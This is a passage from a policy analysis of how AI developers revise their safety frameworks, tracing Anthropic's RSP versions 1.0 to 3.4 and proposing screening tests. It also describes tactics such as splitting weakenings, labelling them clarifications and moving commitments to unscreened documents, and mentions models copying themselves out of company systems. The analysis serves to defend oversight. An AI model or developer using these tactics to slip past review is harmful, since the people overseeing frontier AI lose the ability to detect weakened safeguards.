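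SAB 108 requires both methods because the yearly method misses errors that accumulate slowly, while the total method can miss a large error in one year's income if that error brings the balance sheet back to the right figure. Tarnfield's cut from 240 hours to 152 resembles the second case, since it looks small against the original baseline but large against the previous version. The comparison is imperfect because an accounting error is measured from a correct figure, whereas the first version of a safety commitment may have been wrong.

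Companies might split up a construction project to avoid needing a permit from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the EPA's New Source Review programme, a large industrial plant needs a permit, and usually modern pollution controls, if a project would raise emissions by a "significant" amount, which for nitrogen oxides is 40 tons a year. A plant that wants to add 105 tons could present the work as three projects of 35 tons each. The EPA therefore requires companies to count projects as one if they are "substantially related", technically or economically. Under an interpretation that it published in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2018, it presumes that projects three or more years apart are unrelated unless evidence shows a connection.

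This test combines a time window with a question about purpose, so waiting three years is not necessarily enough to avoid it. For an AI framework, the equivalent question would be whether several weakenings belong to one plan or rest on one justification. The best evidence would usually be in the company's internal drafts and proposals, so an outside screener would struggle to apply the test.

NEI's guide to the nuclear rule similarly lets a plant assess several elements of a change together if they depend on each other, or if the plant makes them together to solve one design or operating problem. The plant must assess unrelated changes separately. This guidance defines what counts as one change but doesn't create a running total.

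Under the NRC's formula for radiation doses, a large increase can pass as two smaller ones. In the fuel-handling example, a plant needs approval to raise the dose from 25 rem to 65 in a single change. But it could make two unrelated changes, years apart, that each pass on the formula. The first raises the dose from 25 rem to 45, an increase of 20 against an allowance of 27.5. The second raises it from 45 to 65, another 20 against an allowance of 25.5. The fixed guideline of 75 rem still limits how high such a series can raise the dose.

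### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's policy is the best place to look for similar chains in AI because the company has kept every numbered version public since 2023. The focus on Anthropic here does not mean that it has weakened its commitments more than other developers have.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | When it would evaluate or report |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever the safeguards for a model's risk level are not ready | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months |
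| 2.0, October 2024 | If equivalent interim safeguards are not possible; also before training a similar or stronger model without the required security | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them | A public risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis of significantly more capable models |

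In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's risk level. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It added in a footnote that the danger of other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The policy allowed an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would consult governments before using it. Anthropic told the British government in a statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that the promise to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

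Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but the details had changed. If the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place at once, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic would remove a model from use, or delete its weights, only if such measures were not possible, which it considered unlikely. If a model in training was as capable as one that needed the higher security standard, Anthropic would still pause its training until that standard was in place. In place of the promise about finances, the company would "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

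Anthropic also widened the exception. It could now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The changelog listed neither this wider exception nor the interim measures, though it was meant to cover only the most notable changes. Interim measures can be a sensible improvement, since a quick safeguard that works as well as the planned one protects people just as much, but the wider exception looks like a weakening.

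Smaller revisions followed. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the next level's evaluations by the time Anthropic developed models at the current level. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard, which had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, so that it excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic's reason for the narrowing was that the threats behind the standard did not depend much on the few employees able to steal a model. Neither revision changed the sentence about pausing, but the narrower standard was easier to meet, so Anthropic was less likely to have to pause for failing to meet it.

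Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, removed the general commitment. The company now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models able to automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. Many of its former requirements became recommendations for the whole industry.

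Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had found that models could approach a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed it, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. If one careful developer paused, less careful ones might also be left to set the pace of AI development. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund add another reason that they attribute to the company: if crossing a threshold means a costly pause, a developer has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed it. They warn that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but judge that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards.

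Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics, partly because the exception for competitors had always made the commitment conditional. Yet they observe in a footnote that the 2023 exception was narrow and that version 2.0 broadened it. Version 3.0 makes openly conditional a promise that, in the version just before it, already depended on competitors' behaviour, but compared with version 1.0, it abandons a promise that explicitly ruled out competitors' models as an excuse. The 2024 revision therefore made the 2026 one look smaller. A moving baseline has this effect whether or not anyone had the later step in mind, and nothing in these documents suggests that anyone at Anthropic did.

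Some later changes strengthened the policy. Version 3.1 stated that the company could still pause in other circumstances. Version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on policy changes, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The company has also continued to delay models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had held back a release to develop new protections and might delay it further in January. A company that drops a promise to pause can still pause, but outsiders lose a written standard they could cite if it chose not to.

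### How often Anthropic promised to evaluate its models

The other chain concerns the timing of tests for dangerous capabilities. Version 1.0 required these tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in technique. It also required them every three months, to catch gains made after the main training through fine-tuning and better tools.

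Anthropic originally paired the fourfold interval between tests with a buffer. It aimed to set its warning tests to trigger while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly passed one round of tests and then grew fourfold before the next should still have been below that level. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold interval but replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts, because Anthropic did not think the science was good enough to set a precise buffer. The policy therefore no longer specified a margin large enough to cover a fourfold increase between tests.

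Version 2.0 also extended the three-month interval to six months. On its policy page, Anthropic said it had reviewed its own compliance and found that its latest evaluations finished three days late, but that the delay had let staff get more out of the models and so produce better tests. According to the changelog, the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. This is a good reason, and a reviewer could check it by asking whether the tests became more thorough once the teams had more time.

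Version 3.0 replaced the compute trigger with risk reports published every three to six months. When Anthropic releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must also publish an analysis of how the new model affects the risks. This requirement depends on Anthropic's judgement rather than a measured increase in compute, and a fourfold increase no longer triggers a test of a model still in training. But the reports assess overall risk, cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use, and give the public more information than the earlier policy promised.

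Version 3.4 then let each report describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic takes the full six months between reports, the latest complete account could be about seven months old when the next one appears, although separate analyses of much stronger models would fill part of the gap. Anthropic said it wanted to write thorough reports without having to add last-minute developments. The same revision required Anthropic to disclose the existence of every redaction, but reduced the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

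### What each design would have flagged

Neither chain looks like Tarnfield's ten equal cuts. Doubling an interval from three months to six would exceed almost any tolerance, and removing the pause commitment in version 3.0 was clearly a large change. The chains are weak evidence that developers split weakenings to get past review, and Anthropic had no screening test of this kind to get past. But they do show what a reviewer misses by comparing each version only with the one before it.

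A test that compared each version with the one before it and allowed small losses would have flagged the longer interval in version 2.0 and the end of the pause commitment in version 3.0. It might have passed the wider exception for competitors, especially if the screener relied on the changelog, which omitted that change. It would also have found no loss in version 3.0's calendar interval, since "every 3-6 months" is no longer than the previous version's six months.

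Zero tolerance would have flagged versions 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 3.0, and version 3.4 for its later cut-off date and smaller audience for unredacted reports. Most of these revisions would have needed full review anyway because of their other changes. For the small ones, reviewers might have had to meet to consider a single footnote.

If reviewers in 2026 had used version 1.0, from 2023, as a fixed baseline, they would have seen that the maximum interval had doubled from three months to six, that the sixfold buffer was gone, and that the policy had once rejected the argument from competitors. The baseline would have been less useful for commitments added later. For example, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers, which version 1.0 did not. If a later revision removed that power, only a comparison with a more recent version would show the loss.

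A running total would have helped most with the pause commitment, provided that the register linked that commitment to the security standard. The total would then have included the interim measures and wider exception in version 2.0, the narrower security standard in 2.2 and the removal of the commitment in 3.0. Without the link, the change in 2.2 would have counted only against the security standard, and a reviewer of the pause commitment might not have known about it.

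A 12-month window would have done worse. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 came 16 months apart, so by February 2026 the wider exception and the longer interval would both have dropped out of the count. A three-year window would have included every step since the first version. Zhu's figures are limited in a similar way, because they measure how much each revision weakened a policy but not how far the policy had moved from its first version.

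### Honest iteration and fair resets

A cumulative test could penalize a developer for correcting its mistakes. Anthropic said in version 1.0 of its policy that it would make "course corrections", and a first attempt at a new kind of document is likely to need many. Suppose Tarnfield's threshold of 50 tasks was too low and the right figure is 80. If Tarnfield raises the threshold in steps as evidence comes in, a test with a fixed baseline will flag almost every step, and will keep flagging later revisions because the original threshold was wrong. Staff may then put off corrections to avoid the paperwork. A developer might also promise very little in its first framework so that later revisions are less likely to be flagged.

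A flag leads only to review, not to a ban on the change, which partly answers the objection. Reviewers who agree that 80 is right can approve it and make it the new baseline, so Tarnfield is flagged for the correction only once. The objection is strongest if the baseline can never be reset. But if resets are too easy to get, a developer can reset the baseline after every few cuts, and the test is again comparing neighbouring versions.

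A reset is most justified when evidence shows that the original commitment measured the wrong thing or required something that did not help. For example, a threshold that models can reach by reciting textbook facts should not remain the standard. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for testing every six months, but not for dropping its pause commitment. There, it argued that the world could become less safe if it paused alone, which depends on what competitors and governments would do. It did not find that pausing would fail to reduce the danger from its own models. A reviewer who accepted Anthropic's argument would be approving a change of strategy, and should first see the full change from the 2023 promise.

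Before resetting the baseline, reviewers must compare the new text with the old baseline, not just with the last version. The FDA's device clearance process fails here because each clearance sets a new baseline, even if the device wasn't tested afresh. A reset should also cover only the commitments that the reviewers examined. Otherwise a developer could rewrite its entire framework, win approval for the headline changes and reset the baseline for everything else without review.

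The passage of time or a new version number alone doesn't justify a reset. A developer also shouldn't be able to approve its own reset, because it has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic's board currently approves changes to the company's policy after consulting the trust, so the decision is made above the staff who draft the text but still inside the company.

SAB 108 is a model for making a reset visible. When the SEC introduced the double test, many companies had old errors that had been immaterial under the method they were using. SAB 108 let them correct their opening balances once, without restating earlier years, as long as they disclosed each error and explained when and how it had arisen. An AI developer could do the same by publishing the old commitment, the new one, every step between them, and the evidence for starting afresh. Anthropic already does something like this for the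 non-binding goals in its safety roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the dated wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, so readers can still check the result against the original goal.

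## Can a weakening pass as a clarification?

A weakening can pass as a clarification if the screening test accepts the developer's own description of the change. Tarnfield, the invented developer, lets wording-only changes skip full review, and its own staff decide which changes qualify. Splitting up a weakening takes several revisions, each within the tolerance, but relabelling it as a clarification can get a weakening of any size through in one revision.

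The question is difficult partly because people call three different things clarification. Tarnfield promises its outside reviewer "at least 20 working days of access" to the model. Changing "outside" to "external" is rewording, because every reviewer gets the same access as before. Specifying "access to the public version of the model" is a choice of reading, because the old text left open whether a reviewer could also test the model with its safeguards switched off, and the new text rules that out. Changing 20 days to 10 is a rule change, because the old text could not be read as allowing 10.

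Honest disagreement arises most often when a revision chooses one reading of an ambiguous commitment. Tarnfield can truthfully say that it never promised more, even if a reader sincerely thought it had.

### How the case test works

In a case test, the screener applies the old and new wording to the same concrete cases and checks whether any outcome differs. If the old wording is ambiguous, the screener applies each reasonable reading of it. If the new wording gives the same outcome as every old reading in every case, the change looks like rewording. If it always matches one old reading but sometimes differs from another, the developer has chosen a reading. If no old reading matches it in every case, the developer has changed the rule.

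A reviewer might ask Tarnfield for the model without its safeguards, to see what a thief could do with a stolen copy. If Tarnfield refuses, it breaks its promise on the broad reading of "access" but not on the narrow one. The new wording matches the narrow reading, so Tarnfield has chosen the less protective of the two, even if its staff call the edit a clarification.

A single case with different outcomes proves that two texts differ, but they may still differ even if every tested case matches. A developer that picked its own cases could easily avoid those that would reveal a difference. Somebody else should write the cases and focus on those close to a threshold, where small differences in wording matter most.

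### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, on the grounds that other dangers could then develop very quickly. The threshold also defines a "highly capable" model. Anthropic's promises to delay development in certain competitive situations apply only to highly capable models, and so does its minimum requirement for outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. If the threshold is harder to reach, those commitments take effect later.

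In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. Readers told the company that this was ambiguous, and Anthropic acknowledged on its policy page that the phrase could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first meaning and rejected the second.

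A footnote in version 3.1 contains the numbers for a case that separates them. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used in training grows threefold and the efficiency of the algorithms also grows threefold, for a combined growth of 9×. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81×, so doubling the rate of progress means growth of 81× in one year. In general, if *G*₀ is normal yearly growth and *G* is actual growth, then

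speed-up = log *G* / log *G*₀

and the speed-up reaches 2 when *G* = *G*₀².

Suppose AI tools double every researcher's productivity while computing power still grows threefold a year. Assume, generously, that algorithms then improve twice as fast, by 9× a year instead of 3×. Combined growth is 3 × 9 = 27× a year, a speed-up of only 1.5. To reach 81× without faster growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27× a year, three times their normal speed. Doubled productivity therefore crosses the threshold on the reading Anthropic rejected but falls well short on the one it adopted.

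Version 3.1 also replaced the threshold's 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and required that automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling. It added a separate way for models to cross the threshold, by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

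In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a second comparison. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. The table applies all these wordings to four cases, assuming a historical rate of 9× a year.

| Case | 3.0, productivity reading | 3.0, overall progress reading | 3.1 | 3.4 |
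|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI doubles researchers' output and growth rises to 27×; without AI it would be 9× | Crosses | Does not | Does not | Does not |
| B. Growth stays at 9×; without AI it would have slowed to 3× | Crosses | Does not | Arguably crosses | Does not |
| C. Growth rises to 27×; without AI it would have slowed to 5× | Crosses | Does not | Crosses | Does not |
| D. Models could replace every researcher, but a chip shortage holds growth at 9× | Unclear | Does not | Crosses | Crosses |

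The results for version 3.1 match neither reading of version 3.0, so by the case test Anthropic changed the rule rather than just choosing between readings. Version 3.1 is less protective than the productivity reading in case A and more protective than the overall reading in cases C and D.

Anthropic's descriptions of the revision were also mixed. The changelog calls it "mostly clarificatory" but adds that the new threshold "involves some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent". The policy page mentions only "minor updates". A screener who stopped reading the changelog at "mostly clarificatory", or read only the policy page, would have let the revision through.

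Good evidence supports Anthropic's account of its intent. Version 2.1 of the policy, from 2025, defined a similar threshold as roughly 1,000× growth in effective compute in one year, with no reference to researchers' productivity. Anthropic's technical reason is also sound, since doubling the work that goes into research does not necessarily double its output.

Discussion had raised the question of whether AI would cross the threshold if it only kept progress from slowing down, as in case B. In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that it would not, because the forces slowing progress might keep cancelling out AI's help, leaving no runaway acceleration. Case B arguably crossed the threshold under version 3.1, which required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, whereas version 3.4 requires that greater acceleration "seems likely".

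Case C is the clearer test of version 3.4. Progress in that case has already sped up, and AI has made it more than double what it would otherwise have been, so the model crosses the threshold under version 3.1 but not under 3.4. This change makes the rule less protective, and Anthropic's changelog accurately says the update "revises" the threshold. But compared with the overall reading of version 3.0, version 3.4 gives the same result in cases A to C and a more protective one in D. A reviewer who assumed that reading would see Anthropic mostly returning to its February position, while one who compared version 3.4 only with 3.1 would see a weakening.

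These hypotheticals are close to current conditions. Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

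The July rewording may nonetheless have made no difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's wider assessment that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. If AI accounts for three quarters of it, progress without AI would be 1.25 times the earlier rate, and AI has multiplied that by only 1.6. On these figures, the comparison already in version 3.1 is harder to satisfy than the one Anthropic added in July.

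In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, despite the narrower wording. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on what the company expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones.

Outsiders would struggle to check any of this with real figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A case test doesn't need that evidence, because the screener can invent the figures.

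### Other changes under mild labels

Version 3.1 says that Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances. This is close to a genuine clarification, because nothing had prevented the company from pausing before, and the new sentence commits it at most to considering a pause.

Two less noticeable edits in the same version do change outcomes. Under version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each risk report, while under version 3.1 Anthropic "will solicit comprehensive internal feedback". If the only comments came from colleagues who helped write the report, Anthropic would break the 3.0 commitment but might still meet the 3.1 one. The changelog lists the topic but not whether the edit strengthened or weakened the commitment.

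The other edit concerns which unreleased models a risk report must cover. Version 3.0 covered models posing significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Version 3.1 covers models posing risks beyond those of the models in an earlier report. Suppose Anthropic has already reported on one powerful internal model and then builds another that is equally risky. The old wording covers the second model, but the new wording covers it only if the company uses it for large-scale autonomous research. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid analysing the same risk twice. But Zhu found that neither of the company's written accounts mentions the edit, and the policy page refers to further "smaller edits for style and clarity".

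In version 3.4, Anthropic used the word "clarifies" for a change to external review. Several reviewers may now split the unredacted report between them, as long as together they cover all of it. Version 3.1 had required a full review with at least one external reviewer, which most naturally means that one reviewer reads the whole report. If three reviewers each read a third, none of them can check whether the argument in one part relies on a doubtful assumption in another. Splitting the report does, however, let specialists concentrate on what they know.

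Version 2.0, from 2024, contains a plainer mismatch. Under the heading "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models", Anthropic explained which attackers its stronger security standard covered. It then said it had removed the weaker standard's commitment to protect models against scaled attacks and distillation (training a copy on a model's answers), on the grounds that models under that standard had not reached dangerous levels of ability. Under a second heading, "Clarified requirements for deployments with trusted users", it introduced different safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted outsiders. Anthropic disclosed both changes in the text below the headings, so they would fool only a test that sorted changes by heading. The outside commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also points out that the old policy used the term "containment", which also covers a model that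 copies itself out of the company's systems, while the new one refers only to security.

Other developers also describe weaker commitments in mild terms. Microsoft had promised an explicit discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, but in 2026 it changed this to "at least every twelve months". Its changelog, which Zhu quotes, describes the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". An eleven-month gap between discussions would have broken the old promise but is allowed under the new one. The explanation is credible, since California requires an annual review, but a legal minimum doesn't prevent a company from meeting more often. Google DeepMind reported that it had "sharpened" capability levels when it had removed a number from one of them, and Anthropic called its narrower security standard in version 2.2 a "minor revision".

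### Two engineering cases

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant in 2010 and 2011. These machines pass heat from radioactive water inside thousands of thin tubes to clean water outside them. Edison treated the new ones as like-for-like replacements under 50.59, the nuclear screening rule. It sought the NRC's advance approval for amendments to some technical specifications, but not for the design itself. Yet each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and used a different alloy and different tube supports. In January 2012, less than a year after one reactor restarted with its new generators, a tube leaked. Inspectors found that tubes were rubbing against each other and wearing thin. Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013.

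Official inquiries differed over the screening. An NRC inspection team reported in July 2012 that Edison had reviewed the major design changes in line with 50.59, though it left open a question about methods of analysis. In October 2014 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's inspectors had missed chances in 2009 to spot weaknesses in Edison's screening and evaluation. As a result, the NRC could not be sure that Edison had reached the right conclusion.

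Neither inquiry found that Edison had used the label to escape review, though the inspector general was examining the NRC's conduct, not Edison's motives. But in 2004 an Edison vice president had written to the manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, that the new generators would not be a like-for-like replacement. Mitsubishi's analysis of the failure recorded that its designers had considered changes that might have reduced the problem, and that one drawback was that they would be hard to justify under 50.59. Both companies maintained that they had believed the design was safe.

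An NRC review might not have caught the fault anyway. Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated the steam's speed by a factor of three or four, so anyone relying on its results would have judged the design acceptable. A case test has the same weakness when its outcomes depend on a technical prediction, because a screener who chooses the right case can still get the outcome wrong.

In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS, software that could automatically push down the nose of the 737 MAX. Notes of the discussion, published in September 2020 by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee, show that employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could mean greater certification and training demands. So they proposed to describe it outside the company as an addition to "speed trim", an existing system that adjusts the aircraft's tail, and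 to keep the name MCAS internally. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed.

The committee concluded that Boeing had wanted to avoid the extra demands. The notes do not show that anybody in the discussion thought MCAS was dangerous. At that stage Boeing meant it only for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. The description also had some technical basis, since both functions moved the same part of the tail. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Faulty sensor readings triggered it before crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

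Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. That case concerned the later extension of MCAS, not the 2013 discussion. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. The committee identified many failures besides the label, so nobody can say whether a different label would have prevented the crashes.

### What courts and the NRC do with the label

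American courts often have to decide whether an amendment clarifies a rule or changes it, because a clarification can usually apply to past events and a change usually can't. In *Levy v. Sterling Holding* (2008), a federal appeals court considered whether the old text was ambiguous, whether the new text was meant to resolve the ambiguity, and whether the resolution was consistent with the old text and with how the agency had previously treated the matter. The appeals court in Chicago has deferred more to agencies, generally accepting an agency's statement that it is clarifying a rule unless the new version plainly contradicts the old one.

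Anthropic's choice of overall progress over productivity would probably pass all four questions in *Levy*, with version 2.1 as evidence of earlier practice. But those questions are about whether it is fair to apply a new text to old conduct, not whether the new text requires less. A court could therefore accept a choice of the weaker reading as a clarification, even though a safety reviewer ought to see it.

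The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for quality-assurance programmes, which set out how a plant checks its own work, comes closer to what a screening test needs. A plant may change its programme without prior approval only if the change does not reduce the programme's commitments. The commission's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999) summarises a petition in which NEI, the industry's trade body, noted that the commission had adopted this restriction in 1983 because some plants had changed their programmes until they no longer met its regulations.

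NEI complained that the rule led to long debates over what counted as a "reduction in commitment", estimated that approvals cost over $1 million a year, and asked the NRC to use the 50.59 criteria instead. The NRC refused because nobody could calculate how a change in training or organisational responsibilities would affect the reliability of equipment. It was also concerned that NEI, in its guidance, described some changes as administrative and unrelated to safety. The effects of changes to AI frameworks are hard to calculate for the same reason, since many of the commitments concern who reviews a decision and what the company tells the reviewers.

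The NRC instead listed six kinds of change that do not count as reductions:

- adopting a newer quality standard that the NRC has approved
- using an exception that the NRC has approved elsewhere, if its reasons also apply to the plant
- replacing specific job titles with generic ones that clearly show the job's function
- replacing detailed organisation charts with generic charts or descriptions
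- deleting text that repeats a standard the plant already has to follow
- reorganising staff, if those who check quality keep their authority and their independence from cost and schedule.

Whether a change qualifies as a clarification depends mostly on the conditions. Tarnfield could replace "Chief Safety Officer" with "the executive responsible for safety" under the rule on job titles. According to Zhu, Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". That change would not qualify because the new phrase did not identify who would do the job.

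However, the list has a gap because its opening words also exempt "administrative improvements and clarifications" without defining either. That wording remains in the rules for newer reactors, eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule on packaging and transporting radioactive material exempts punctuation and editorial changes only if they are "non-substantive", but it doesn't put even that limit on "clarifications". Plants must still submit to the NRC any changes that don't reduce their commitments, so an inspector can challenge the label later.

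The newer reactor rules treat emergency plans more strictly. A company that changes its plan needs an analysis showing that the change does not reduce the company's ability to perform an emergency function, and calling the change a clarification does not meet that requirement. The company must also report the change, with a summary of the analysis, within 30 days.

### Screening by effect

The easiest defence is to give the screener a redline without the developer's explanation, so that a heading beginning with "Clarified" can't influence the screener. This would have caught both Microsoft's longer interval and the loss of protection against distillation in Anthropic's version 2.0. But the screener still needs a way to decide which of the remaining edits matter.

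A closed list of permitted edits settles the trivial changes. For an AI framework, it might contain spelling, formatting, dates, version numbers, new changelog entries, and cross-references that still lead to the same text. It should not contain "clarifications", or even "rewording", because deciding whether two phrases mean the same is the judgement the list is meant to avoid. Zhu found 15 altered passages in Anthropic's version 3.1, six of them editorial. A closed list would pass three of those six: the version number, the date and the changelog entry. The other three, two one-word insertions and a permissive sentence, would go on to the case test, since a single word such as "may" can change a promise.

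That leaves 12 passages for the case test, which should clear the three remaining editorial ones and send the other nine to full review. This is manageable for a short revision. For a complete rewrite like version 3.0, writing cases for every altered passage would take far longer, and the developer might as well go straight to full review.

The case test then needs a rule for revisions that adopt one reading of an ambiguous commitment. If they all pass, a developer that wants to weaken a commitment has an incentive to argue that the old text was ambiguous, and with enough ingenuity it can find ambiguity almost anywhere. If the test instead treats adopting the less protective reading as a weakening, the developer gains nothing from that argument, because the change goes to full review either way. A revision that adopts the more protective reading can pass.

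This rule could deter developers from fixing ambiguities in good faith. A developer that fixes one has to go through a review, while a developer that leaves the text alone and quietly follows the lenient reading does not. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it disclosed that it had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomous ability without updating its policy, although the old text could be read as requiring an update. It believed that the new tests were better, resolved the ambiguity in version 2.0, and said that it intended to "proactively clarify policy ambiguities" in future. A rule that discouraged such disclosures and clarifications would be a bad one.

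The test could allow a short review of a chosen reading if the developer has dated evidence that it always intended that reading, such as an earlier version, an internal guide or a past decision. Anthropic could have cited version 2.1 to support its choice of overall progress, but not its other changes to the threshold. Until a review is complete, the more protective reading should apply, much as courts may read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. A developer then gains nothing by leaving a sentence unclear and has a reason to ask for the review.

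One drawback of the second adjustment is that Anthropic would have had to treat doubled productivity as crossing its threshold while it waited for a decision, although it probably never meant that. Critics could also delay ordinary edits by proposing far-fetched protective readings. The test should therefore count only readings that the developer has acknowledged, or that several independent readers reach without prompting. Both readings of version 3.0 would qualify, since readers raised the ambiguity and Anthropic agreed it existed.

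Some people would go further and refuse even well-meant repairs once a model has reached a threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He would rather see developers honour thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count. That would make the commitments more dependable, but it would also bind developers to their drafting mistakes when those mistakes do the most harm. Full review under the old wording is a reasonable compromise, because the developer can still correct the mistake but can't exempt itself in the meantime.

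None of these rules applies if the developer changes its interpretation without editing the text. Anthropic's policy assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Someone has to make these calls, but if the officer settles an ambiguity in a memo, the decision won't appear in a redline. A developer that adopts the case test should therefore also log such interpretations and screen them as if they were revisions.

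## What happens when a commitment moves to another document?

If a commitment moves to another document, a screener who reads only the framework sees a deletion. The developer can truthfully explain that it was tidying up and that the promise still stands. It can then weaken the commitment in a document that nobody screens. Tarnfield, the invented developer, could use a handbook this way to cut its reviewer's access from 20 working days to five.

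A move can also change what a commitment requires even if its wording stays the same, because the new document may define its terms differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats, and leaves legal definitions to separate documents. The threshold in California's law is much lower, and a single incident meets it by killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A promise to report catastrophic risks would therefore cover more if Anthropic moved it from its voluntary policy to its legal compliance document, and less if it moved the other way.

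The rules for later changes may differ too. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. In its compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, it promises only a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, according to Zhu. But California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer fails to follow its published framework, so a commitment may become easier to enforce when it moves into that framework.

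### Where a commitment can go

The table ranks five destinations by how much outsiders lose, starting with the least.

| Destination | What outsiders can still do | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Another public policy that keeps its old versions | Read and compare every version | Screening of later edits, unless the test covers both documents |
| A public page that doesn't keep old versions | Read the current text | The earlier text, and often any notice of a change |
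| A section of non-binding recommendations | Read and compare every version | The promise itself |
| A document that only a regulator sees | Ask the regulator about it | The text |
| An internal document | Take the developer's word for it | Any way to check that the commitment still exists |

The order of the third and fourth is debatable. A recommendation is public but not binding, while a promise in a regulator's files may remain fully binding. Anyone who trusts the regulator to compare versions could reasonably prefer the filing. The filing ranks lower here because the regulator may not have the staff to compare versions, and nobody else can.

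OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how the fourth kind can arise. OpenAI describes it as the public summary of a Safety & Security Framework written for the EU's code of practice. If OpenAI weakened a detail that appears only in the full text, the EU's AI Office might notice, but readers of the summary could not. The code accepts public summaries, and there is no sign that OpenAI has used this one to hide anything.

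It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has dropped a commitment or moved it to an internal document. Zhu could record a commitment as relocated only if the new document was public. In the eight revisions with an account, Zhu recorded 31 commitments as removed, but some of those may still be in staff manuals.

### Anthropic's security audits

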